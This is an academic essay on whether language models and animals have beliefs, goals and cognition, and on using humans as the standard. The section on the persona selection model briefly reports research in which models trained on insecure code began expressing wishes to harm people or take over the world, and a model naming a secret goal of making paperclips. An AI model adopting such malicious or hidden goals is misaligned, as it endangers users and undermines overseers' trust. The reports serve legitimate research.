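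Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, report weaker results for models from the same year. They wrote sentences with up to six nested clauses, half of them plausible and half absurd, such as one in which a mailman seats a waiter. Without extended reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. With three or more nested clauses, the models did better on the plausible sentences, and this advantage grew as the number of clauses increased. Extended reasoning recovered much of the loss. On the easiest questions about absurd sentences with six nested clauses, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 43% to 92%.

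Madhusudan and colleagues argue that a model that analysed sentence structure would do equally well on plausible and absurd sentences. But people also rely on plausibility when a sentence is hard to follow, so they may not meet this standard. The researchers' own test of people, with 24 volunteers, is too small to settle the question. The volunteers scored 39% on plausible sentences with three nested clauses and 72% on those with four, and much of this pattern is probably due to chance.

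### Methods that are not human

Even when a model does a task as well as people do, a critic may say it lacks the ability because it works differently. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". Their example is a model that has learned a general method of addition that differs from ours. They say it can add, because what matters is whether its method is general and robust. In an earlier version of their paper, they contrast this with a model that looks up answers in an enormous table of memorised sums. That model could not add, because it would have no answer for a sum outside the table.

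Millière and Rathkopf accuse some linguists of this chauvinism. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition often deny that language models really know grammar, because the models are statistical systems trained to predict words. Millière and Rathkopf reply that models do appear to represent the nested structure of sentences internally, even if they don't compute it the way linguistic theories propose.

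There is good evidence that language models and people use different methods. Lappin describes an experiment in which both rated how natural sentences sounded. When people read a sentence after other text, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale. Seeing a picture first has almost no such effect on people, who seem to set it aside. The picture does affect the models' ratings, though these still correlate closely with people's.

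The argument is convincing for addition and grammar, where we can say what counts as success without mentioning how people achieve it. It is harder to apply to beliefs and desires, because there is no agreed result that a system must produce to count as having them. Someone who thinks a belief is a particular kind of internal state can therefore care about a model's mechanism without being a chauvinist, as long as they don't assume the mechanism must be the same as in humans.

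### Humans as the yardstick

Millière and Rathkopf consider an objection that resembles the general argument for starting from humans. According to this objection, human cognition seems to be the right standard for judging language models, because humans are the only undisputed example of beings that think with language, and the models acquired their abilities from data that people produced.

Some argue that whether humans are a suitable yardstick for language models depends on how we use the comparison. On this view, we can, and presumably must, begin by comparing models with ourselves, but human abilities should only suggest what to look for, and should not be conditions a model has to meet. We must also leave it to experiments to determine whether a model has an ability. If we defined reasoning as something only living tissue can do, for example, no test could provide evidence that a language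 model reasons. As researchers learn how models work, they can revise their categories, and may end up with some that have no human counterpart.

This answers the part of the objection about undisputed cases well, since our certainty about humans supports using them only as a starting point. It answers the part about training less completely. Because models learned from human writing, we have more reason to expect them to resemble us than we would for an arbitrary machine, but it is hard to say how far the resemblance goes.

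Using humans as the standard can also narrow research. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They accept that such terms are often useful, but examine five underlying assumptions that may hold the field back. Two of these are that models must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate them with tests meant for people. The glow-stick example counts against the first, since that model improved its answer without writing out any steps.

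### Predicting an assistant from human psychology

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops Claude, argue for using human psychology to predict how chatbots behave. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training because it needs to do so to predict text. If a story says that Linda has asked David for a reference and that David secretly wants the same job, the model can continue it well only by taking account of what each of them wants and knows. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to.

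Their best evidence comes from surprising effects of training. When researchers trained models to write computer code with security flaws, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The two have no obvious technical connection, but a person who secretly inserted flaws into someone's code might well be malicious. Writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice in a person or a character, and when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for it, the wider effect disappeared.

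One group of researchers looked for these characters inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that occurs in response to quotations from morally dubious characters. The pattern was more active in versions of the model that training had made malicious, and the researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. This is stronger evidence than resemblance in behaviour, because it shows that the model uses some of the same machinery for the Assistant as for characters in stories.

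Other evidence fits the theory less well. Some models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, before correcting itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a competent character but lacks the skill, like a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C and has a scientist character repeat the error. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If humanlike behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour only shows a lack of skill, the theory needs to predict which failures will occur.

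The Assistant character may not explain all of a model's behaviour, either. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant a harmless task about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. The model then finished the user's message, so it was not writing the Assistant's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it usually favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the version without post-training gave both outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues remain unsure whether a model could have goals that do not belong to any character it plays.

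Some of the characters are not human, because the models also learned from stories about machines. Marks and colleagues report that when they gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it completed the sentence with making paperclips. This is a stock example of a dangerous AI's possible goal, and they think it very unlikely that training had rewarded it. Knowing science fiction may sometimes be more useful than knowing psychology for predicting what a model will do.

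### What imitation is evidence of

An assistant's connection with human writing makes it predictable, but also gives us a reason to distrust what it appears to reveal. Schwitzgebel and Pober develop this into an argument about consciousness by comparison with animal mimicry. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which are toxic, and birds avoid both. A monarch's pattern is a sign of its toxicity, but the viceroy has the pattern because of how birds react to it, so the pattern alone is not a sign that the viceroy is toxic.

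A toy that says "hello" has the same structure. When people say "hello", they normally intend to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers knew how children would take it, and not because it intends anything. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are much more complicated mimics. If a model writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, the main explanation is that people have written such things. Had they written something else, a model with only pre-training would have done so too, even if the capital were the same. Their argument about consciousness is as follows:

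1. When something is a mimic, a feature it has copied is not normally enough to show that it also has what the feature indicates in the original.
2. Many AI systems are mimics of features that indicate consciousness in people.
3. So we cannot infer that these systems are conscious from those features alone.

Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a viceroy butterfly might be toxic after all, and that a model might be conscious. The easiest way to imitate having a feature may even be to acquire it. An animal could hardly behave for generations as if it had a long-term memory unless it had one. But they argue that someone who believes a model is conscious needs a further argument, and they doubt that any available today would persuade most experts.

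*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) challenges this sort of doubt. We have no direct access to other people's consciousness, so we rely on how they behave and interact with us. If an AI system behaved in exactly the same way, it would be inconsistent to doubt its consciousness and not theirs. But we can also consider how the behaviour came about. A signature is good evidence that its owner signed a letter, but much worse evidence if we learn that a forger has been practising it, even though it looks the same. Schwitzgebel and Pober would therefore give the benefit of the doubt to visitors from another planet, whom nobody had designed to sound like us, but not to a chatbot that spoke just as well.

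People easily overlook this difference. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They recommend describing a system's capacities one at a time, so that people don't treat skill in conversation as evidence of understanding, feeling and moral judgement all at once.

### Successful predictions and real beliefs

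The persona selection model and the mimicry argument are compatible, because Marks and colleagues ask what an assistant will do, while Schwitzgebel and Pober ask whether an inner state is present. In the story, David wants the job himself, so we can reasonably predict that he will write Linda a lukewarm reference, even though David does not exist and nobody actually has that desire. Marks and colleagues say that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant as a character, but that attributing them to the underlying model is more questionable.

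When a language model imitates people accurately, our knowledge of people helps us predict what it will write, but its writing becomes weaker evidence of its own mental states. For example, if a model imitates frustrated people, knowing about frustration will help us predict its words. But if a model that felt no frustration would write the same words just as often, reading them shouldn't change our opinion about whether the model is frustrated, just as a dog's guilty look shouldn't change its owner's opinion.

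Some philosophers deny that, once the predictions succeed, there is a further question about whether the system really has beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, apply Dennett's later view that a system has beliefs if attributing them lets us predict it efficiently, accurately and robustly. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who thinks the companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion. Birch points out that different data centres may process successive steps of one conversation, so no single running copy of the model takes part in all of it. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation, not inside any one copy, and that we could not realistically predict the conversation by tracing the computations.

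Keeling and Street see that their argument might also imply that fictional characters have minds. When two friends play Dungeons & Dragons, we can predict the game by attributing desires to a ruthless queen and a bard. Keeling and Street deny that these characters have minds, because the players' minds explain the game more simply and robustly. They reject the parallel explanation of a chatbot conversation, in which the language model is a mind playing a part. Their argument therefore depends on what the model itself is like, which Marks and colleagues consider an open question. It also depends on Dennett's theory of belief, and Keeling and Street claim only that their conclusion is plausible if that theory is.

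Someone who rejects the theory can still look for evidence that imitation doesn't explain. Post-training provides some, because developers also reward models for correct answers and for achieving goals, as Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge. Suppose a model is repairing a program. If it says it wants the program to work, that is weak evidence of a goal, because it may be copying what people write. If it tries one repair after another, looks for information it lacks, and stops only when the program runs, its behaviour meets Bennett's condition that a goal should unite actions with nothing else in common. The model could have learned this persistence from human programmers, but copying can explain less of its behaviour as the problems it solves become less familiar.

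Studying a model's internals can add to this evidence, as the Othello experiment did. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) mentions the possibility that the mechanisms behind an AI system's mimicry are functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour. If so, the case for attributing beliefs and goals would no longer rest on the model's words. As with the worm, we would learn less from the mechanisms about whether the system has experiences.

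## Standards that do not take humans as the measure

Besides asking whether a language model repairs a program the way a person would, we can ask whether it has a goal by a standard that would apply equally to a worm or a fly. Dennett's rational norm was one attempt at such a standard. Philosophers and scientists have since proposed others, which differ in what we must examine to apply them.

| Proposal | What researchers examine | What counts as having the ability or state |
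|---|---|---|
| Biogenic approach | What an organism does to stay alive | At a minimum, coordinating movement with sensing |
| Literalism | Measurements of behaviour or of nerve cells | Fitting a mathematical model that also describes the ability in people |
| Evolved characters | Versions of an ability in many species | Having some version of the ability, as biologists define it across species |
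| Mathematical intentional stance | How a system's internal states change and what it does in each | Changing as an agent's beliefs would, and acting as its goals require |
| Revisable categories | Anything that seems to have the state | Nothing fixed in advance |

People play some part in all five standards, if only because they supplied the words "belief" and "goal". The question is whether a system must still resemble a person to count as having beliefs and goals.

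### Starting from what organisms need

Lyon and Keijzer begin with what an organism must do to stay alive. It has to take in matter and energy and get rid of waste while its surroundings change, so it must keep adjusting its own workings or its behaviour. To do this, it has to distinguish between conditions and respond to them as good, bad or neutral for itself. It also has to compare the present with the past, which takes some kind of memory. Lyon has listed 17 principles of this sort, which she and Keijzer use to constrain theories of cognition.

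Some biologists, including Maturana, have concluded that all living things have cognition. Lyon and Keijzer draw a narrower boundary, proposing that the minimal form of cognition is sensorimotor coordination, in which an organism's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movements. A gut bacterium does this without nerve cells as it swims towards food. It compares the current concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds earlier, and turns less often while the concentration is rising. The molecules that steer the bacterium form a different pathway from those that digest the food, so its coordination is distinct from its metabolism.

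By this standard worms and many bacteria have cognition, but it does not follow that they have beliefs. Lyon and Keijzer regard belief and desire as ideas from folk psychology. They want researchers to start from biology to work out what cognition is, and then explain how beliefs and desires arise from it. Humans remain the best source of evidence about human cognition, and a complete theory has to account for them, but a bacterium can have cognition without resembling them.

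The philosopher Fred Adams objects that this counts far too much as cognition. Sims sets out Adams's argument in *A Continuum of Intentionality* to answer it. Adams holds that cognition requires states with conceptual content, which can be true or false. Someone who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing a rise in the average energy of the air's molecules, which is what the warming consists of. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. According to Adams, plants and bacteria only sense, so biologists who credit them with cognition are no longer talking about cognition.

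Sims agrees that cognition requires intentionality, but argues that intentionality comes in degrees. The strong end consists of concepts, which a person can use even when the thing they are about is absent. At the weak end, an organism's internal processes are about a condition in the sense that they prepare the organism to deal with it. Sims gives the example of wild yeast strains that prefer glucose. When glucose starts to run low, they begin making what they need to digest another sugar, galactose, before the glucose is gone. This uses energy now for a later benefit, which Sims thinks distinguishes it from a reflex.

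He also points out that cognitive scientists study many processes that involve no concepts. For instance, a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it stays steady in his field of view, without working out where it will land.

The fielder example shows that cognitive scientists do not keep to Adams's boundary, but the fielder has plenty of concepts, so the example does not show that an organism without any has cognition. The yeast is more relevant, but it has one response to one trigger, falling glucose, so by Bennett's rule we gain nothing by adding that the yeast expects a shortage. It is also unclear whether the yeast's state is about the falling glucose or the coming shortage, which is the same difficulty as with the frog. Sims has to use human concepts to say what the state is about, wording the yeast's standing expectation as "I am always in a nutrient rich environment".

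Adams and Sims both appeal to what cognitive scientists study, and Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, explains why this is unlikely to settle the matter. Cognitive science has split into several competing research traditions. Some treat cognition as symbol manipulation, others as network activity, and others as prediction. All of them produce results and none is obviously false, so Facchin concludes that, for now, nobody has grounds for choosing one tradition's definition over the rest. If so, whether yeast has cognition depends partly on which tradition one works in, and it is more useful to ask what the yeast can do.

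### One equation for people and flies

Biologists write that flies decide and that nerve cells anticipate rewards. Figdor holds that biologists mean these words literally, and in the same sense as when they apply them to people. She calls this view Literalism. She does not insist that all such statements are true. Her main argument is that scientists sometimes explain human and nonhuman behaviour with the same mathematical model. If the model describes decisions in people, she says, it also describes decisions in flies.

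Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to human memory in 1978. Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The model assumes that noisy evidence builds up until there is enough for one answer:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the evidence so far, which starts at zero, and dx is its change over a very short time dt. The drift rate v measures how strongly the evidence favours the right answer. The term dW is a random jolt, and s sets the size of the jolts. The person gives the right answer if x reaches a threshold a, and the wrong one if it reaches −a first. From this it follows that the chance of being right is 1/(1 + e^(−2av/s²)), and that the average time to decide is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With s set to 1, the formulas give these results:

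| Task | Drift v | Threshold a | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hard, but more cautious | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

A harder task makes people slower and less accurate. They can recover the accuracy by waiting for more evidence, but here it takes them more than three times as long.

In 2014 Shamik DasGupta, Clara Ferreira and Gero Miesenböck applied the drift-diffusion model to fruit flies. They used electric shocks to train flies to avoid an odour at a particular strength, then let each fly choose between that strength and another. When the two strengths were closer together, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, and the model fitted these results well. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer than ordinary flies over hard choices but were no more accurate.

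The good fit alone does not show that the flies were deciding anything. Physicists use the same equation for a speck of pollen drifting in a current while water molecules jostle it. If we released the speck midway between two nets, we could use the formulas to calculate how likely it was to reach each net and how long it would take on average, but the speck would not be choosing a net. Figdor herself compares the drift-diffusion model to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for sharks and cod as well as for predators and prey on land. But Alfred Lotka also used such equations for imaginary chemical reactions, which involve no predators or prey.

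Figdor could reply that pollen is the wrong comparison. The fly's x stands for evidence about odours that the fly uses to control where it goes, whereas pollen does not use its position as evidence for anything. This is a good reply, but it relies on a particular construal of the model, in Godfrey-Smith's sense. We need a reason to adopt that construal for flies, and we cannot get one from the equation.

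García Rodríguez makes a similar objection in *Cognition beyond the human domain* (2020), quoting Figdor's own remark that the experiment "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". If we already accept that flies decide, the model can help us work out how they do it, but we can't use it to answer someone who doubts that they decide at all. García Rodríguez imagines the last human alive, surrounded by mindless machines that look and behave like people. The simplest explanation of the machines' behaviour, that they have minds, would be false.

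Findings from inside the fly can justify the construal better than a good fit can. In 2018 Miesenböck's laboratory reported that in certain of the fly's Kenyon cells the voltage builds up until the cell fires, over about the time the fly takes to choose. FoxP affects how fast this happens. Something in the fly thus seems to play the role of x, so it is reasonable to say that the fly accumulates evidence. It is still unclear what that evidence is evidence of. The modeller knows that the fly is comparing odours, but x is only a number, so we cannot tell from the model whether the fly believes that one side is dangerous or merely that it smells stronger.

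Some of Figdor's opponents say that flies have only a lesser property than human decision-making. She answers that they describe this property only by what it lacks compared with ours, and so assume the human standard she is questioning. Her objection is fair, but a critic can avoid it by naming an ability that matters for its own sake, such as weighing the same odour differently when hungry. Researchers could then test both flies and people for that ability.

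Literalism also applies to parts of animals. In the temporal difference model of learning, a learner changes its prediction of a reward based on the gap between the reward it predicted and the reward it got. The activity of some nerve cells also fits this model, so Figdor accepts that they anticipate. Citing nerve cells that anticipate may not seem to explain how a person anticipates, but she replies that the same equations can explain something at both levels. The equations may do so, but her reply does not show what we learn by also saying that the nerve cells anticipate.

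According to Figdor, scientists apply a psychological model to people first and take its vocabulary from them. A fly doesn't have to look or feel like a person for the equation to apply to it, so Literalism does avoid a human standard. Its weakness is that a good fit is too easy to achieve.

### Teeth, tusks and memories

Figdor later proposes sorting mental abilities the way biologists sort body parts. Biologists distinguish a character, which they define across species, from a phenotype, which is one species' version of it. A human canine and a narwhal's tusk are the same character, regardless of size or use, because they develop in the same way and in the same position in the jaw. As Figdor remarks, no biologist treats the cat's skull as the standard for skulls and finds other animals' skulls incomplete. She wants psychologists to stop treating human memory and reasoning as standards in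 this way.

Figdor (2024), in *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, uses menopause to show what scientists can discover when they do not define a trait by its human form. Scientists once thought that only humans go through menopause, but killer whales and pilot whales do too. They could discover this only because they had not defined menopause by a human lifespan. Similarly, human reasoning is unique to humans by definition, but research should be able to reveal whether reasoning in general is unique to humans.

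Her main psychological example is episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's past. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term in 1972, when the evidence consisted mainly of what people said. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which they let scrub jays, birds that hide food, hide both worms and peanuts. The jays prefer worms, but worms soon rot, while peanuts keep. After four hours the jays searched mostly where they had hidden worms, but after five days those that had learned that worms rot searched for peanuts. They seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

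Tulving replied in 2005 that true episodic memory requires awareness of reliving one's own past, and that only humans have this. Clayton and James Russell suggested a broader definition that requires only remembering an event from a particular point of view in space. A jay might do this in its own way. Figdor (2023), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, prefers their definition because it leaves open whether jays have episodic memory until someone has studied them. She admits that it is speculative, since scientists have no accepted test for consciousness in other species.

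But common descent probably cannot show that jays and people have the same ability. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and the ability may well have evolved separately in each line. Figdor allows for this, since she treats how to define a character and why two species share it as separate questions. Acoustic communication, for example, evolved separately in birds, mammals and amphibians, and biologists still count it as one character. But she then has to find something other than descent that makes the jay's memory and ours the same ability. Biologists can use position and development to identify teeth, but so far they have identified memory mainly by what it does.

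Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, explain the problem with defining memory by its job. Biologists count a dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin as different parts because their structures differ, even though they do much the same job. A dolphin's flipper, a bat's wing and a human arm have the same underlying structure, so biologists count them as one part with three uses. If we define memory by its job, we may be grouping together things with different underlying structures, as we would if we counted flippers and fins as the same part.

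Krickel and Goddu propose looking at how an ability develops. In insects, a gene called Ultrabithorax makes a wing develop as a hindwing. When biologists switch it off, a forewing grows in the hindwing's place. Other genes control the wing's colour and shape. If a similar mechanism controlled whether an animal developed a certain kind of memory, researchers could trace it from species to species. Krickel and Goddu present this as the start of a research programme, not a finished test.

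Figdor's proposal is therefore more of a plan than a working standard, especially for belief, which nobody has yet defined as a character. It does lead her to a useful criticism of biologists who attribute cognition to all living things. They define decision-making, for instance, roughly as combining information from several sources and then acting, which both a bacterium and a person can do. But the evolution of multicellular bodies changed behaviour so much that it would be surprising if this ability had stayed the same. Figdor does not deny that bacteria or plants might have some cognitive characters, but she wants evidence that the ability is the same across these different organisms.

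In her scheme, humans are one species among many. They still influence which abilities researchers try to define, since episodic memory was on the list only because Tulving had noticed it in people.

### Reading beliefs from a mechanism

Some researchers have tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into mathematics. In 2022 Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo proposed a definition for systems that receive inputs and produce outputs. To interpret such a system as an agent, we assign a belief to each of its internal states, in the form of probabilities about the outside world, and we assign the system a goal. The interpretation has to pass two tests:

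1. When an input moves the system from one state to another, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives for the old belief and that input.
2. In every state, the system must do what best serves the goal according to its belief.

Consider a heater with two internal states, A and B. At every step its sensor sends the signal "cold" or "warm". Whatever its earlier state, the heater is in state A and heats the room after "cold", and is in state B and stays off after "warm".

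Suppose we interpret the heater as believing that the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at each step, whatever it was before, and that the sensor is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, it should be 90% sure that the room is cold after a "cold" reading and 10% sure after a "warm" reading, so we assign those beliefs to states A and B respectively. Its goal gives one point for heating a cold room or staying off in a warm one. In state A, heating earns 0.9 points on average and staying off earns 0.1, so it should heat. In state B, the values are reversed, so it should stay off. The interpretation therefore passes both tests.

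Other interpretations pass as well:

| Interpretation | How sure it is that the room is cold, in A | In B | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 90% | 10% | Heat cold rooms and not warm ones |
| Doubtful | 60% | 40% | The same |
| Perverse | 10% | 90% | Heat warm rooms and not cold ones |
| Indifferent | 90% | 10% | None, since every result is equally good |

On the perverse interpretation, the heater believes that its sensor is wrong 90% of the time. When the signal is "cold", it concludes that the room is probably warm, and it heats the room because it wants to heat warm rooms. Even on the sensible interpretation, the heater's behavior does not determine its goal exactly, because it would behave identically if it cared up to nine times as much about cold rooms as about warm ones, or the reverse.

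The tests do exclude some interpretations. Suppose the heater believes that a room has an 80% chance of staying as it was. By Bayes' theorem, a "cold" signal should make it 96% sure that the room is cold if it was in state A, but only 76% sure if it was in state B. The signal puts it in state A either way, and one state cannot represent both beliefs. Different starting beliefs would not help, because two "cold" signals in a row should always leave it surer that the room is cold than a "warm" followed by a "cold", unless it ignores its sensor altogether. The heater cannot store that difference, so we cannot credit it with this belief about rooms.

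Following Davidson and requiring the beliefs to be true would not settle which interpretation is right. If the sensor is reliable, this requirement would exclude the perverse interpretation, but it would also exclude the sensible one. Real rooms tend to stay cold or warm, and the sensible interpretation works only if the heater doesn't believe this. We would have to require only that the heater be mostly right, and decide for ourselves which mistakes to allow.

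In 2024 Simon McGregor, Virgo and a co-author who publishes as timorl took a more general approach. They attribute to a system states that combine features of beliefs and desires, and they allow for agents with limited abilities. They proved that every system, including the lectern in Dennett's example, has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. They also showed that such a description can pick out a system uniquely if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history of inputs. An agent would choose at random only between options it considered equally good, so another system that always took the first of those options would fit the description just as well.

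A description can thus determine what the heater does, but more than one description fits that behaviour. The mathematics supports Dennett's claim that even a very complex system has a unique interpretation only in practice. It also shows that passing the tests cannot distinguish agents from everything else. To do that, researchers have to add something like Bennett's condition, which both the heater and McCarthy's thermostat fail.

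### Categories that researchers can revise

Allen uses his comparison with gold to argue against defining intentionality before studying it. Carbon, which he also mentions, is a clearer example. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, but diamond is hard and clear while graphite is soft and black. A chemist who had defined carbon by its appearance could never have discovered that they were the same element. Likewise, something that looks quite unlike a human belief might turn out to be the same kind of thing.

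The research could also show that intentional states are not all of one kind. Facchin points out that jade, long regarded as one kind of stone, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Allen accepts that intentional states may prove so varied that no useful theory covers them all, and that scientists might then drop the category, as they dropped earth, air, fire and water as elements. He therefore sees an advantage in philosophers' disagreement about intentionality, because each definition suggests a different comparison between people, animals and computers. Researchers can try out each comparison without accepting the theory behind it.

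The comparison with chemistry has a weak point, because nobody knows whether beliefs have anything comparable to atomic structure. Once chemists understood atoms, they had a good reason to classify substances by atomic structure rather than colour. If dogs and people shared the same brain mechanism for some belief, but a program with a very different mechanism behaved more like people than dogs did, it would not be obvious whether to attribute the belief by mechanism or by behaviour.

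In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2024), the philosopher Alexandria Boyle argues that when researchers ask whether animals have some human capacity, we can understand them as asking whether the animals' capacity belongs to the same natural kind as ours. A natural kind, such as gold, is a group that exists in nature and not only in our way of sorting things. The human capacity is then a sample to compare others with. Philosophers of biology use the term "investigative kind" for a group whose members scientists presume to belong together for a reason they haven't yet discovered. Memory could be such a group, with human memory as its first known member. Whatever scientists found to unite the group would determine what else belonged, and might exclude some of what people now call memory.

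Boyle (2020), in *Don't Ask*, adds that researchers' theoretical interests help determine what they are classifying. Suppose one researcher wants to test a drug for human memory loss on scrub jays, and so needs to know whether their memory works by the same mechanism as ours. Another wants to predict where jays will look for food, and needs to know only what they can remember. The two could agree on every experiment and still disagree about whether jays "really" have episodic memory. Boyle thinks such disputes can look merely verbal but come from a deeper disagreement about the purpose of classifying memories, and that classifying them for its own sake makes no sense.

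This is good advice for researchers, and it gives humans the smallest role that still lets research begin. But we can't yet use it to decide whether a worm has goals. It also works only if researchers are willing to give up their first examples, which bacteriologists were slow to do with the Gram stain.

### Whether neutral tools are modelled on people

Lyon and Keijzer suspect that some tools that seem neutral are modelled on human beings. Their main example is the Turing machine, an imaginary device described by Alan Turing in 1936 that became the theoretical basis of the modern computer. It reads a symbol on a tape, looks up what to do in a fixed table of instructions, writes a symbol and moves along the tape. At the time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations by following instructions, and Turing designed his machine to capture what such a person does. The tape replaces paper,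 and the machine's internal state replaces the person's state of mind. Lyon and Keijzer argue that when cognitive scientists later described all thinking as computation, they were modelling it on a human being doing calculations.

The idea of computation is not peculiar to people, although Turing modelled his 1936 machine on a human clerk. The machine's origin does not limit what it can describe, just as the foot, a unit originally based on the human body, can measure any length. In the same year, Alonzo Church defined computation by rules for rewriting formulas, without imagining a clerk, and his definition covers exactly the same calculations as Turing's. Mathematicians have since shown that a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours can also carry out all of these calculations.

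The human influence is easier to see in how researchers used the idea. Early programs proved theorems and played chess, and Turing's later test for intelligence was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Researchers also tended to assume that a system senses something, represents it, makes a plan and then acts. That may suit a chess player, but the baseball fielder doesn't need a plan. Someone who looked only for planning would overlook much of what animals do well.

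The same distinction applies to the newer tools. The drift-diffusion equation comes from physics, and only the word "decision" comes from people. Bayes' theorem specifies how an agent ought to revise its beliefs, and people often fail to follow it, so a system that passes Biehl and Virgo's tests may be quite unlike a person. But their definition assigns beliefs and goals separately, as folk psychology does, and in a simple organism the two may not be separate. Sims, for example, describes the yeast's state as both indicating a coming shortage and triggering a response to it. The combined states that McGregor and his colleagues use would suit such an organism better.

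### Which standards could apply to machines

The biogenic approach applies only to living things, at least for now. A robot can coordinate its movements with its sensors, but it has no metabolism for this coordination to support. Lyon and Keijzer set aside the question of whether engineers could build cognition into a machine. The evolutionary proposal does not apply directly to machines either, because they share no ancestors with animals. Figdor says that we do not yet know which biological details matter to cognition, so we cannot say how cognition in evolved organisms relates to information processing in machines.

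Literalism could apply to machines. Scientists now apply psychological words only to living things, but Figdor says this may be temporary, given advances in artificial intelligence. If a programmer wrote the drift-diffusion equation into a program, so that it accumulated noisy evidence up to a threshold, the program would fit the equation exactly. That fit would be a poor reason to say that the program decides, so for machines in particular, a Literalist also needs to consider what the program uses the evidence for.

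The mathematical tests apply to any system with inputs and outputs, including a language model, but everything passes them in some way, so passing means little by itself. Very general definitions of mental abilities have the same drawback. Figdor cites one that defines memory as, roughly, any change in a system's internal structure that results from experience and alters the system's later responses. People, plants and computer programs can all have memory in this sense, but the definition does not distinguish remembering yesterday's breakfast from having learned to ride a bicycle.

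Allen's approach includes computers from the start. Researchers could give a faulty program to a language model, a person and a simple script that tries every possible change in turn. They could then alter the fault, remove a tool or give misleading error messages, and see which of the three adjusts its methods and still gets the program to run. If the model succeeded by adapting in ways that no fixed list of responses would predict, it would meet Bennett's condition, even if no person would repair programs that way.
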